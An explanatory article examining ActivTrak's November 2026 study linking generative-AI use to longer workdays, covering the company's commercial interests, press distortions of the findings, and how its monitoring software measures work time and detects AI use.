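# How ActivTrak's November 2026 AI workday study measured AI use and work time

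## What ActivTrak studied and what it announced

ActivTrak, a software company in Austin, Texas, sells employers a product that monitors how their staff use computers. At the end of October 2026 the company released *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), an announcement comparing people who use generative AI at work (programs such as ChatGPT, which produce text, code or images on request) with people who do not. It drew coverage in the United States, New Zealand and Ukraine within about two weeks. Some of that coverage went further than the company's headline and presented the difference between the groups as an effect of AI on people's hours.

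The release page is dated Thursday, 29 October 2026. That is consistent with Gil's (2026) report for the technology site Gizmodo, *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, which is dated 3 November and places publication in the previous week. Most other coverage followed in the first half of November.

The ActivTrak Productivity Lab, the company's research arm, examined the computer activity of 9,140 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information, usually at a screen) at 467 companies. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) gives the exact dates as 1 April to 25 September 2026. The lab did not survey the workers. It used telemetry, which is activity data recorded automatically by software, in this case by ActivTrak's monitoring program on each worker's computer. The lab sorted people into non-users and light, regular and heavy users of AI,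 mainly by their daily minutes in AI tools, and compared the groups' averages.

The headline claim is that AI users had average workday spans of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, against 7.6 hours for non-users. The 90-minute gap is therefore the largest in the comparison, not the typical one. The span is the length of the workday as the study reports it, and may include time not spent actively working. ActivTrak also reported that heavy users switched between applications more often than non-users, worked in shorter uninterrupted stretches than light users, and spent a smaller share of their time in formal meetings than non-users.

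### The company's stake in the result

ActivTrak sells products that address almost every question the study raises. Customers use Workforce to manage staff and measure the impact of AI on their work. They use Workflow, a newer product, to find repetitive or inefficient work and decide where AI or automation would be worthwhile. On 13 April 2026, twelve days into the period the study covers, the company launched AI Insights. In the launch text, which TechIntelPro ran as *ActivTrak Launches AI Insights for Measuring AI Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2026), the company said the product shows customers how their organisations use AI and whether that use brings results.

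ActivTrak cites the lab's research when it presents these products. In announcing a line of "Workforce AI Services", it listed the lab's findings on AI use alongside new product features. In another announcement, about a strategic investment and a user count above one million, ActivTrak put the lab's reports under the heading of market authority and called itself the definitive authority on workforce trends. The chief executive also used company data in an August 2026 commentary, Fortune's *ActivTrak CEO* (2026), on what 120,620 workers reveal about AI.

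ActivTrak probably does best when customers keep buying AI but are unsure what they are getting for it, so none of this gives it a simple motive to make AI look bad. Gabriela Mauch, who heads the lab and is also the company's chief customer officer, advised business leaders to treat AI use as a means to measurable gains, according to *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026). AI Insights is meant to measure such gains. The study's other main theme is relevant to Workflow. ActivTrak reported that people who reach AI through a web browser switch applications far more than people whose AI tool sits inside their main program, and it called the burden of this switching a "swivel-chair tax". An employer who accepts that finding has a reason to redesign how work gets done.

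Other vendors publish quite different results on the same subject. Royle reports in *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* that in research from Zoom, a video-call company that sells AI tools, workers get back 30 minutes a day thanks to AI.

ActivTrak's commercial interest may have influenced which comparisons its lab published and how it worded them. Outside checking is therefore more valuable than it would be for researchers with nothing to sell, though the interest doesn't make ActivTrak's averages wrong.

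### Earlier figures from the same lab

The lab had published on AI and working time before the October release. The last two editions of its annual *State of the Workplace* report used much larger samples.

| Published | Workers | Organisations | What ActivTrak reported about the workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 218,900 | 777 | 36 minutes shorter overall; 8 minutes longer for AI users |
| March 2026 | 163,638 | 1,111 | 2% shorter overall |
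| October 2026 | 9,140 | 467 | Up to 90 minutes longer for AI users than for non-users |

The figure rose from 8 minutes in ActivTrak's 2025 report to 90 in the new study. Even the smallest gap in the new study, 8.4 hours against 7.6, is 48 minutes, six times the 2025 figure. Differences in method could account for the increase even if nobody's workday changed. The new sample includes only knowledge workers, and the new analysis separates heavy AI users from light ones. In the 2025 report, the average time in AI tools was just under 10 minutes a day, so the average user that year would count as a light user under the 2026 definition. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the rise reflects a change in working life and how much reflects a change in method.

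In both annual reports, the average workday got shorter while AI use rose steeply, which a reader who saw only the October headline would not guess. This also fits a little awkwardly with the idea that AI lengthens the workday, but it doesn't contradict it, because many other things affect the average and the mix of companies differs from one report to the next.

The lab had already taken a firm position on workload, as opposed to hours. In *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), the release for the March report, ActivTrak argued that AI makes work faster and denser without reducing it. The report states, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads," a sentence that reached a wider public through Fortune's *AI isn’t reducing workloads, it’s straining employees* (2026). According to Landymore's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, that earlier work compared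 the same employees' activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. The October release instead compares different people, which provides weaker evidence of AI's effects.

### What ActivTrak disclosed

The public record of the study consists of the press release, Mauch's remarks and news reports based on them. Sugue's account is the most detailed, with the thresholds for the user groups, the definition of after-hours work, and separate figures for software engineers and operations managers. It explains more of the method than many corporate releases do. No full report, dataset or technical appendix has been found.

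Neither Sugue nor Gil reports the number of workers in each of the four groups, the spread of individual workdays around the averages, or any statistical test. They also don't explain how the lab chose the 467 companies or whether it adjusted the averages for occupation, seniority or employer.

Of these gaps, the lack of a statistical test probably matters least for the headline figure. Suppose, for illustration, that individual workers' average spans vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. If the study had only 100 heavy users, the standard error of their average would be 1.5 hours divided by the square root of 100, or 9 minutes. A 90-minute difference from a large group of non-users would be about ten times that. People at the same company tend to keep similar hours, which would increase the standard error, but chance alone would still be a poor explanation. Chance could more easily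 explain the smaller differences in the study, such as the one in application switching.

The makeup of each group is a more serious unknown. ActivTrak must have had job titles for at least part of the sample, because it reported results for two occupations. But it did not break down the overall averages by job, so it is not clear whether heavy users and non-users do the same kind of work. The sample also works out at about 20 workers per company, compared with about 147 in the March report. The lab may have kept only certain jobs, or only people with complete enough records, or it may have drawn a small sample from each customer. Each method would produce a somewhat different set of workers, which could affect the result.

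### Telemetry, self-report and the question of effect

ActivTrak emphasised that it used recorded behaviour, not a survey. Survey answers about how long people work or how much time a tool saves them depend on memory, judgement and what people are willing to admit. That last problem may be large for AI at work. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. A log of keystrokes and open windows is not affected by such embellishment, but it does not show why someone was at the keyboard or whether the work was any good.

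Surveys from the same autumn gave more positive results than ActivTrak's study. Kemp (2026), writing for the polling company Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that people who often use AI at work think it has cut the time they spend writing and looking things up. Most of them see no difference in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of the workers among them use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours a week or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

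These answers and ActivTrak's logs can both be right, because saving time on a task doesn't necessarily shorten the workday. An hour a week is 12 minutes a working day, and someone who saves 12 minutes on a draft may spend them on another task and go home no earlier.

Self-reports and telemetry also measure different things. A worker who says that AI saves her an hour is estimating its effect by comparing her week with the week she would have had without it. Her estimate may be poor, but it is an estimate of the right thing. ActivTrak's telemetry may record her actual week quite accurately, but it has no record of the week without AI, so the lab can only observe a difference between her and someone else.

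Suppose a company gives its first AI licences to engineers who already work nine-hour days, and none to a support team on seven-and-a-half-hour shifts. On the first day, the logs will show AI users working 90 minutes longer than non-users, even though AI has not yet changed anyone's hours. ActivTrak's figures may well include some true effect of AI, but accurate logging alone cannot separate it from a pre-existing difference like this one.

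### How the claim changed in the press

ActivTrak wrote in its headline that AI users "have" longer workdays, which describes a difference without stating its cause. In the same release, Mauch, the head of the lab, made a causal claim. She said the company's research shows that AI use "contributes to longer workdays", and most outlets quoted that sentence. Reporters who later wrote that AI lengthens the day therefore had some basis for it in her statement.

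The wording first shifted from the span of the workday to time spent working. Gil's article said in its text that AI users' workdays "spanned" a number of hours, but its headline had them "working" up to 90 minutes longer. Moore (2026), in *'The goal can’t simply be AI usage'*, a TechRadar report of 4 November, also had people working up to 90 minutes extra every day. The Village Україна's *Люди, які користуються ШІ на роботі, працюють до 90 хвилин довше щодня* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Gil's article, said in its text too that AI users work 8.4 to 9.1 hours a day. The distinction matters because the span of a workday may include lunch and other breaks.

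Other outlets reported the difference as an effect of AI use. Sugue's headline says AI use lengthens workdays, although her article mostly uses milder language, saying that heavier use is "linked to" more switching and that users "can have" longer days. The headline on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*, says only that regular AI users spend more time working, but the line beneath it says that AI lengthens workdays instead of shortening them.

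Some coverage kept the distinction. Gil offered alternative explanations for the result. People who already worked long hours may be more likely to take up AI, AI may encourage people to take on more work, or sorting through poor AI output may take time. The Village Україна carried much the same list. Tech Times UK said explicitly that the analysis does not establish that AI causes longer hours and that the spans are not necessarily active work, but both cautions appear well below a headline about users "working" longer.

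The account that strays furthest from the study is Wilkins (2026), *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, which Futurism published on 8 November, crediting Gizmodo for the story. The article's summary calls the study a "survey", although ActivTrak had stressed that it was not one. It also calls the workday span the "active workday" and attributes to heavy users alone a range, 8.4 to 9.1 hours, that covers AI users in general. Wilkins presents the result as a sign that workers forced to adopt AI are becoming less efficient. The published figures don't measure how much anyone produced, show who was forced to use AI, or compare the same workers over time.

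## How the monitoring software records a working day

ActivTrak's software measures the length of a working day separately from the time a worker spends at the keyboard. Futurism's phrase "active workday" doesn't distinguish between the two. The software also has several other measures of time, all built from the same log. ActivTrak's help pages explain how the measures work in the product that employers use. They don't describe the October study, and the lab may have processed its data differently. But the lab can only analyse what the software recorded, so the product's rules limit what it could find out.

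### From the log to a daily total

An employer installs a small program, which ActivTrak calls an agent, on each worker's computer. The agent logs which application or website the worker is using and for how long. ActivTrak says it also records the date and time the worker opened each one, a short description and the name of the program file. The log also contains the user's name and the computer's name, time zone and network addresses. Depending on the employer's plan and settings, the agent can add the full web address, the text in the window's title bar, and screenshots when an alarm goes off. ActivTrak counts only mouse movements, clicks and key presses in the window the worker is using, so a chat program open in the background should not add to the count.

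The agent encrypts these records and sends them to ActivTrak's cloud platform. According to ActivTrak's guide to time measurement, the platform then matches each person's activity across devices, removes duplicates and sorts the activities into categories that the employer has set up.

The agent uses keyboard and mouse input to separate active time from passive time. By default, it switches a worker to passive after two minutes without input. Those two minutes still count as active time, according to ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time*. Passive time then runs up to a cut-off, after which the agent records nothing until someone uses the keyboard or mouse again. This is meant to count time spent reading, watching and listening without counting long breaks.

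ActivTrak's documents give different default cut-offs. In the *Glossary*, a person who walks away for 15 minutes gets two active minutes and three passive ones, and the remaining ten are inactive. In an example in the article on active and passive time, two active minutes are followed by five passive ones, so tracking stops after seven. The *Insights Data Glossary* supports the shorter limit, since it counts a break as starting after more than five minutes of inactivity. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, because the longer limit would add only six minutes a day for someone who leaves the desk three times.

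The employer's settings can matter much more. An administrator can change either limit or let passive time run indefinitely, in which case a break begins only when the worker locks the computer or logs off. Changes apply only to new records, and ActivTrak says it cannot recover or adjust old ones. By default, the agent also stops collecting active time after 60 minutes on a single activity.

Administrators also class each application and website as productive or unproductive, and any they have not classified are "undefined". ActivTrak cannot detect what a person is doing when there is no input, so it gives passive time the class of whatever the worker was doing just before. Because the classes describe programs rather than the work done in them, an hour spent adjusting fonts in a spreadsheet counts as productive time, and an hour of useful work in a new, unclassified tool does not.

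ActivTrak then adds up the records for each person and day. Two of the totals have similar names but different contents:

- Screen time = productive time + unproductive time + undefined time
- Work time = productive time + offline meetings

Screen time covers everything the worker does on the computer, including shopping, and can be split into active and passive time. Work time leaves out shopping and adds meetings away from the computer. ActivTrak finds those meetings in the worker's Outlook or Google calendar, if the employer has connected it, and uses them to fill gaps when the computer was inactive. It also records the first and last computer activity as the start and end of the day.

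### One day measured four ways

Maria is an invented financial analyst. Her employer has connected its calendars to the software and uses the default settings, with the five-minute cut-off. The table shows, in minutes, how the software would treat her day.

| Time | What Maria does | Active | Passive | Offline meeting | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 | Spreadsheets and email | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
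| 10:30–12:00 | Meeting in a conference room, on her calendar | 2 | 3 | 85 | 0 |
| 12:00–13:00 | Reads a contract on screen, scrolling every four minutes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 13:00–13:45 | Lunch | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| 13:45–14:00 | Online shopping | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14:00–15:15 | Writes a report, checking figures in a spreadsheet | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15:15–16:00 | Unscheduled call on her mobile phone | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
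| 16:00–16:30 | Tries new software that her employer has not classified | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16:30–17:30 | Email and spreadsheets | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 hours 30 minutes | 306 | 39 | 85 | 80 |

Maria has 5 hours 6 minutes of active time and 39 minutes of passive time, for a total of 5 hours 45 minutes of screen time. Her work time excludes the 15 minutes of shopping and the 30 minutes in unclassified software but includes 85 minutes of offline meeting time, which brings it to 6 hours 25 minutes.

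Maria would probably say she worked seven and a half hours, counting everything except lunch and the shopping. Work time is the closest total, but it omits 40 minutes of the phone call and all her time in the new software, and it includes the first five minutes of lunch. Her first and last activity are eight and a half hours apart, an hour more than she worked.

If Maria's employer had set no limit on passive time and she had never locked her computer, the software would have recorded the meeting, the lunch and the phone call as passive time in productive applications. Her screen time would have risen to 8 hours 30 minutes and her work time to 7 hours 45 minutes for the same activities.

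The study's data came from 467 employers, who may well have chosen different settings. It is not clear whether the lab adjusted for this, and it could not have done so fully, because nobody can recover minutes that an agent never collected. The time between a day's first and last activity should depend less on the passive settings than screen time or work time does, though a computer left unlocked in the evening could still affect it.

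### Work the agent misses

The agent records only what happens on the computer where it is installed. ActivTrak describes versions for Windows, macOS and ChromeOS. The agent does not record emails a worker answers on a phone, documents she edits on her own laptop, notes on paper or conversations in the corridor. Calendar data can add a scheduled meeting to the record, but not the unplanned talk afterwards. It may also add a meeting that never took place, if the worker forgot to delete it and was away from her desk.

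Some work on the monitored computer can also go uncounted. ActivTrak's guide describes a typical morning with 45 minutes of passive time while someone listens to a team call. With the default settings, the agent would stop counting time about five minutes after the listener last touched the mouse. The rest of the call would count only if she moved the mouse now and then, if calendar data filled the gap, or if her employer had raised the five-minute limit.

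To protect privacy, administrators can limit what ActivTrak records. They can set tracking schedules so that agents collect nothing outside working hours, or put people on a "Do Not Track" list, which stops collection from their devices altogether. At a company with a strict schedule, an employee who returns to her laptop at nine in the evening appears to have finished work at five. Unless the lab excluded such companies or treated them separately, their employees' workdays would seem shorter than they were.

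Errors like these may not affect AI users and non-users equally, so they may not cancel out in a comparison between the two groups. People who do much of their work away from a screen have less occasion to use AI on a computer and do more work that the agent can't record. For example, two managers might both work from eight to five. One opens her laptop at eight and uses a chatbot for much of the day, while the other spends his first hour walking round a warehouse and logs in at nine. The software would record her day as an hour longer than his.

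This could account for part of the gap that ActivTrak reported, even if the groups worked equally long hours. The size of that part depends on the jobs in each group. The lab restricted its sample to knowledge workers, which should reduce the problem, but knowledge workers include both programmers who rarely leave their screens and managers who spend half the day talking to people. ActivTrak cautions customers in the *Glossary* that different roles naturally have different time breakdowns, and that productive hours may vary between office and field teams.

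### Fake activity and false alarms

The agent can also count time when nobody is working. Some employees use a "mouse jiggler", a device or program that moves the pointer so that the computer never appears idle. To catch this, ActivTrak checks for known jiggler programs, looks for input too regular to be human, such as clicks at fixed intervals, and flags anyone who stays active on one screen for more than 45 minutes. The search for regular input works only on Windows.

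Of the three searches, only that one changes the time record. From version 8.6.7, the agent removes the suspect period from standard reports. Older versions move the worker to passive time and eventually to inactive time. A jiggler program or a long stretch on one screen just triggers an alert, and only if the employer has turned the alarm on.

ActivTrak says its confidence in a single alert is 100% for known jiggler software, 80% for regular input and 70% for long stretches on one screen. The company notes that a jiggler program may be running without simulating anything, so even a 100% alert does not prove that activity was faked. It also says that some sophisticated hardware may escape detection.

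Honest workers can set off the alarms too. ActivTrak's *Glossary* for its false-activity reports gives an example in which two alerts come from an employee testing a macro tool, a program that automates repetitive actions. ActivTrak's *Increased Repetitive Activity (PFA) Alarms on Windows Agent 8.6.7 and 9.0* explains that some gaming mice and laptop trackpads send a continuous stream of signals, which the agent can mistake for fake input while the person is working. ActivTrak offers a fix but warns that it may inflate active time when the person is not working.

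All this probably matters more for an employee accused of cheating than for the study's averages. If a jiggler added two hours to each user's recorded day, one worker in twelve would have to use one to raise a group's average by ten minutes. Faked activity could explain a gap of 48 to 90 minutes only if it were very common, and much more common among AI users, and there is no evidence for either.

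### What "anonymized" means here

The agent's log contains names, although ActivTrak describes the data it later uses for its annual report as "aggregated, anonymized". Employers can look up the productivity of individual staff in ActivTrak's reports, and their plan and settings determine what else they can see. By default, the software hides title bars and the detailed part of web addresses and takes no screenshots, but employers can pay for title bars, full addresses and screenshots. ActivTrak says it never logs keystrokes or uses the camera. The agent registers that someone is typing but does not record what they type.

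ActivTrak's research relies on its customer contract, the *Master Subscription Agreement (MSA)* (2024), which lets the company analyse and sell information derived from customer data on three conditions. The data must not identify any person or organisation, ActivTrak must combine them with data from other customers or sources, and it must present them without revealing who the customer is. Under the contract, employers must give their workers any notice and obtain any consent that the law requires.

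ActivTrak's *Privacy Statement* (2026), which the company updated on 11 November, about two weeks after it released the study, contains similar terms. ActivTrak says it uses de-identified data to market and improve its services and will not try to re-identify anyone, "except as permitted by law". Workers who want to know what happens to their data have to ask their employer.

The contract defines the result but doesn't specify which fields ActivTrak deletes to achieve it. The lab's published work gives some indication of what it keeps. To sort people by their daily AI use, the lab must distinguish one worker's records from another's. The annual report's before-and-after comparison required following each of 10,584 people for nearly a year (ActivTrak, 2026). The lab therefore most likely replaces each name with a code and keeps a separate history for each person. It must also keep some marker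 of the employer and, for at least part of the sample, of the job.

A history like that can be recognisable without a name, for instance if it belongs to the only designer at a small firm. The study reports averages over thousands of people, so its readers cannot identify anyone in it, but a worker's employer can still see her history with the name attached. Removing the names also limits the research, because the lab can't easily ask a worker what she was doing during a two-hour gap.

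### Who is in the sample

ActivTrak says it has more than 9,500 customer organisations and over one million users. The study covered just under 5% of those organisations and less than 1% of the users, an average of about 20 people per company. The lab may have taken around that number from every company, or several hundred from a few large ones and a handful from each of the rest.

Neither Sugue and Gil nor Tech Times UK explains how the lab selected companies or workers. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the small sample. In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) reported on 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations whom the same lab had followed continuously from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. That group is 13 times as large as the October study's sample, and the period overlaps with the study's first three months.

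Limiting the sample to knowledge workers must explain some of the difference. If the lab otherwise chose people at random, the sample would represent ActivTrak's knowledge workers fairly well. But full web addresses and window titles are available only on some plans, and the lab may have needed customers whose settings let it see AI use in that much detail. Such a sample would over-represent employers who monitor more closely, and perhaps those with a particular interest in AI.

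The annual report is more informative on this point because it labels its data sets and identifies findings that come from a smaller one. Its results on work location, for example, come from 401 companies and 130,177 employees for whom ActivTrak had location data.

Those results also show how much the mix of workers can affect the average length of a workday. Hybrid workers, who in this analysis split a single day between home and office, had an average workday span of 9 hours 45 minutes, compared with 8 hours 44 minutes for all employees in the report. But they recorded less productive time than any other location group. If hybrid workers were much more common among AI users than among non-users in the October sample, that alone would widen the gap between the two groups.

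Even a perfect sample of ActivTrak's customers would not represent knowledge workers in general. They come from more than 23 industries and range from small firms to large enterprises, but all of them have chosen to monitor their staff's computers. In the location data, 47% of the companies were remote-first, probably a far higher share than among employers as a whole. Employers also decide which staff to monitor. If they tend to leave out senior managers, for example, the data will contain few senior managers, however the lab draws its sample. People may also behave differently when they know that software is timing them.

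The average workdays that ActivTrak reported are therefore a poor guide to how long people work at companies without such software. The gap between the groups might apply better to those companies, because whatever makes monitored workplaces unusual may lengthen or shorten everyone's day by a similar amount. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, monitored employees felt more pressure than others to fill the time AI saves them with visible activity.

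## How the software detects AI use

The study's comparison depends on knowing who used AI, and the lab could judge that only from what the software detected. In the glossary for AI Insights, ActivTrak defines people at the lowest level of use as those with "no recorded AI activity". If the study defined non-users the same way, they could include people who used AI every day without the software detecting it.

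Sugue does not explain how the lab detected AI use. ActivTrak's documentation explains how AI Insights detects it, but this is only a guide to the study's method. The lab may well have its own rules, since ActivTrak was promising lab reports on AI trends in November 2023, more than two years before it launched AI Insights.

### Standalone AI tools

The software can most easily detect AI when someone opens a program or website that is itself an AI tool, such as ChatGPT. The agent logs the time there as it would for any other site. According to ActivTrak's guide to AI Insights, that time counts as standalone AI use if three conditions hold:

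- The employer classes the tool as productive.
- The tool is in the category "AI Tools & Assistants", or in another category that the employer uses for AI.
- The employer has selected that category on the product's settings page, where "AI Tools & Assistants" is selected by default.

To get a daily figure, ActivTrak divides a person's total AI time by the number of days they were active. For example, 900 minutes over 20 days is 45 minutes a day.

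Employers can select any number of categories, so two companies may count different things as AI. If a company moves its chatbot into a category for office software and doesn't select that category, the software won't count use of that chatbot as AI use. ActivTrak says incorrect classification is the most common reason AI data doesn't show up.

The first condition can also cause the software to miss AI users. ActivTrak treats an AI tool as approved if the employer has classed it as productive, and as unapproved if the employer has classed it as unproductive or has not classed it. Unapproved tools appear in a separate compliance report, but time spent in them does not count as standalone AI use under the three conditions, so an employee who uses a chatbot against company rules could look like a non-user.

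It is unclear whether the lab kept each employer's categories or applied one list of AI tools to all 467 companies. A single list would make the companies easier to compare, and ActivTrak could have produced one with its automatic classification.

### The claim of 90% accuracy

ActivTrak claims that this automatic classification correctly identifies more than 90% of AI tools and websites. The claim comes from an ActivTrak announcement dated 14 November 2023, which HRTech Cube reproduced the next day in *ActivTrak introduces New Capability to Measure AI Usage Trends* (2023). The announcement describes no test, and ActivTrak doesn't say how many tools it checked, who decided which answers were correct, or how often the system labelled an ordinary program as AI.

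The accuracy figure is also three years old. By ActivTrak's count, the average organisation used two AI tools in 2023 and seven by 2025, so the software now has more tools to recognise. ActivTrak has probably edited the announcement since 2023, because it now gives DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot then little known abroad, as an example. It is unclear whether ActivTrak also updated the accuracy figure.

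Even if the figure is right, it refers to tools rather than the people the study needed to classify. In an article comparing predictions about AI with its own data, ActivTrak reported that employees use ChatGPT 27 times more than Cursor, the next most popular AI assistant. A system that recognised ChatGPT but missed a dozen obscure tools would still find most standalone use. Missing a chatbot that a company had built for its own staff would be more serious, and a general list would probably not include it. If that were the only AI tool the company allowed, nearly all its AI users could be classified as non-users.

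### AI features inside other websites

Many people use AI without opening an AI tool. They might ask Gemini, Google's assistant, to draft a paragraph inside Google Docs, or use the AI features in Figma, a design program. Standalone detection misses this use because Google Docs and Figma are not AI tools. ActivTrak has since added detection of this embedded use, and its product page *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work* gives "Google Docs (Gemini)" as an example of how it appears in reports.

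Embedded detection has stricter requirements than standalone detection. The website must be on ActivTrak's list of supported sites. The worker's computer must run Windows and version 10.0.1 or later of the agent, and each browser needs its own ActivTrak extension. ActivTrak says it doesn't support Macs yet. The documentation doesn't explain how the extension decides when someone has started or stopped using an AI feature, which affects how many minutes of use are recorded.

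ActivTrak avoids counting the same activity twice. If a website is in one of the employer's selected AI categories, ActivTrak counts all time there as standalone use and adds no embedded time. It counts AI activity on supported websites outside those categories as embedded use. For example, if an employer leaves ChatGPT out of its selected categories, ActivTrak counts time in ChatGPT as embedded use, even though employees use it the same way.

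### Whether the study used embedded detection

ActivTrak announced AI Insights on 8 April 2026 and opened it to selected customers on 29 May. A release note from that day listed the measurement of embedded AI under "Coming soon", but ActivTrak's *Release Notes* (2026) for another version of the product, dated the same day, mention embedded use as a factor in classifying workers. Embedded detection requires a minimum agent version, and these notes don't specify one, so ActivTrak may have revised them later.

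The feature launched on 12 November, according to Releasebot's *ActivTrak Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's product announcements. That was almost seven weeks after the study's data ended on 25 September, and two weeks after ActivTrak published the results. Even then, collection would start only after the new agent was generally available and the employer had installed the extension.

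The lab therefore cannot have used the released version of embedded detection. Yet the study reported separate results for people with embedded AI tools, so the lab must have identified them in some other way. It possibly had an early version running at some companies, though the published accounts show no sign of one.

The study's terms also differ from the documentation's. The study contrasts embedded AI with browser-based AI, while the product documentation contrasts it with standalone AI. The table shows how some common tools would fit each scheme. The last column is inferred from Sugue's description of embedded tools as those built into software people already use.

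| Tool | Product documentation | Study, probably |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser tab | Standalone | Browser-based |
| Gemini inside Google Docs | Embedded | Embedded, although it runs in a browser |
| Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI | Standalone, if in a selected category | Embedded |
| Copilot in the installed version of Word | Apparently not detected | Embedded, if the lab could detect it |

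The lab may have counted people as embedded users if they used AI-equipped programs like Cursor. ActivTrak's research classifies Cursor as an AI assistant, and standalone detection can find it without a browser extension. This method would fit Sugue's report that software engineers were more likely to use embedded tools and spent 78.5% of their active time in core coding applications.

If this is what happened, the embedded group consisted largely of programmers. Office workers who used only Gemini in Google Docs or Copilot in Word would mostly have been counted as non-users. ActivTrak acknowledged the problem when it announced the new feature, giving the example of a team that drafts with Gemini in Google Docs and "didn't show up as AI users" before embedded detection.

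### Cases the software could miss or misjudge

A manager who dictates questions to a chatbot on her phone between meetings leaves no trace of AI use on her monitored computer. The same is true of someone who uses AI on a personal laptop because the company blocks AI sites.

The feature released in November relies on a browser extension and a list of websites, so it probably misses Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the installed version of Word, where many office workers do most of their writing. Copilot is also available in the browser version, and ActivTrak's glossary gives "Copilot in Word" as an example of embedded AI without saying which version it means.

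Some programmers run AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code in a terminal, a window for typing commands. ActivTrak's software would normally log this as time in the terminal program. An employer could classify the terminal as an AI tool, but then every other command typed there would count as AI use too.

The software could overstate AI use if it counts the code editor Cursor as an AI tool, because an hour of writing code by hand in Cursor would count as an hour of AI use. A colleague with an AI assistant in an ordinary code editor might get more help from AI but have no AI minutes. The software could then record the Cursor user as a heavy AI user and the colleague as a non-user, although they did much the same work.

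**AI agents running unattended.** An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It is unrelated to ActivTrak's own agent. If a programmer gives an AI agent a task and goes to lunch for 50 minutes, ActivTrak's default settings stop recording a few minutes after her last key press, so most of the AI's work goes uncounted. ActivTrak has defined two further levels of AI use for people who manage such agents, but AI Insights does not measure them yet.

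Some AI agents also operate a browser or move the pointer. The AI Insights documentation does not explain how ActivTrak treats this activity. If the software recorded it as human input, an agent that worked until 8 p.m. could lengthen the recorded workday of someone who left at 5 p.m. Such an error would affect only AI users, so it would widen the gap between the groups.

A chatbot left open in a background tab should add nothing to measured AI use. If the chatbot is in the foreground tab when the worker walks away, the default settings limit the error to between five and seven minutes. But if an employer has set no limit on passive time, an hour's lunch could count as an hour of AI use, unless the lab counted only active time.

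Small errors can matter because most people's recorded AI time is short. ActivTrak's article on AI predictions reported that most employees who use AI spend less than 1% of their work hours in AI tools, which is under five minutes of an eight-hour day. One forgotten tab could double that time, and a few missed minutes could move someone into a lower group.

### Why minutes don't measure the AI's share of the work

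Even a perfect record of time in AI tools would not show how much of the work the AI did. For example, one analyst might summarise a long contract in three minutes by pasting it into a chatbot and copying the answer into an email. Another might question the chatbot for 40 minutes to make sure she understands the same contract, then write the summary herself. She would have over 13 times as many AI minutes as the first analyst, even though the chatbot wrote his whole summary.

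The total also excludes time people spend working on AI output after leaving the tool. If the first analyst spends an hour correcting the summary in his email program, ActivTrak records an hour of email. If a new version of a chatbot answers twice as fast, a worker's AI minutes may fall even though the AI does just as much for her.

ActivTrak nevertheless draws conclusions about the work people do with AI from how long and how often they use it. In its guide to AI Insights, it says people at the highest level it currently measures use AI to produce "near-final outputs". But it assigns that level based on how often people use AI, how many sessions they have, what share of their productive time they spend on it and, in some cases, whether they use mainly standalone or embedded tools, none of which shows what the AI produced.

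The company is working on a more direct measure, but it came too late for the October study. From December 2026, employers can opt in to AI Task Analysis, which collects what workers type into AI tools and labels each interaction as human-led, AI-assisted or AI-led. If they don't opt in, the software records only time. Reports based on the labels should follow in early 2027, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement.

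### How hidden users change the gap

Hidden AI users could make the reported gap between the groups either too small or too large. Suppose that people who really don't use AI have an average workday of 7.5 hours, and people who do have one of 9 hours. The true gap is 90 minutes. Now suppose that 20% of the people recorded as non-users are hidden users, who have the same workdays as other users. The average for recorded non-users becomes

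0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.8 hours,

and the reported gap shrinks to 1.2 hours, or 72 minutes. In general, the reported gap is the true one multiplied by the share of recorded non-users who really are non-users. By the same reasoning, if ActivTrak's 90-minute gap contained this error, the true gap would be 90 ÷ 0.8, or about 113 minutes.

That calculation assumes that the AI users the software misses resemble those it detects, which may be wrong. Some could be sales managers who spend half the day with clients and use a chatbot on their phones. The software would also miss much of their other work, so their recorded workdays would be short.

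The table compares the two cases for an invented sample of 800 detected users and 1,000 recorded non-users, 200 of whom are hidden users. In both cases, detected users average 9 hours of work a day and real non-users average 7.5. The true gap is the difference in average recorded workday length between everyone who uses AI and everyone who does not.

| | Hidden users resemble other users | Hidden users have short recorded days |
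|---|---|---|
| Hidden users' average | 9 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Recorded non-users' average | 7.8 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Reported gap | 72 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Average of all real users | 9 hours | 8.5 hours |
| True gap | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |

The hidden users have short recorded days, so counting them as non-users instead of users lowers the non-user average and raises the user average. This makes the reported gap 42 minutes too large.

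Wrongly recording workers as AI users can have a similar effect. If programmers who write all their code by hand in Cursor work unusually long days, counting them as AI users raises that group's average work time for reasons unrelated to AI.

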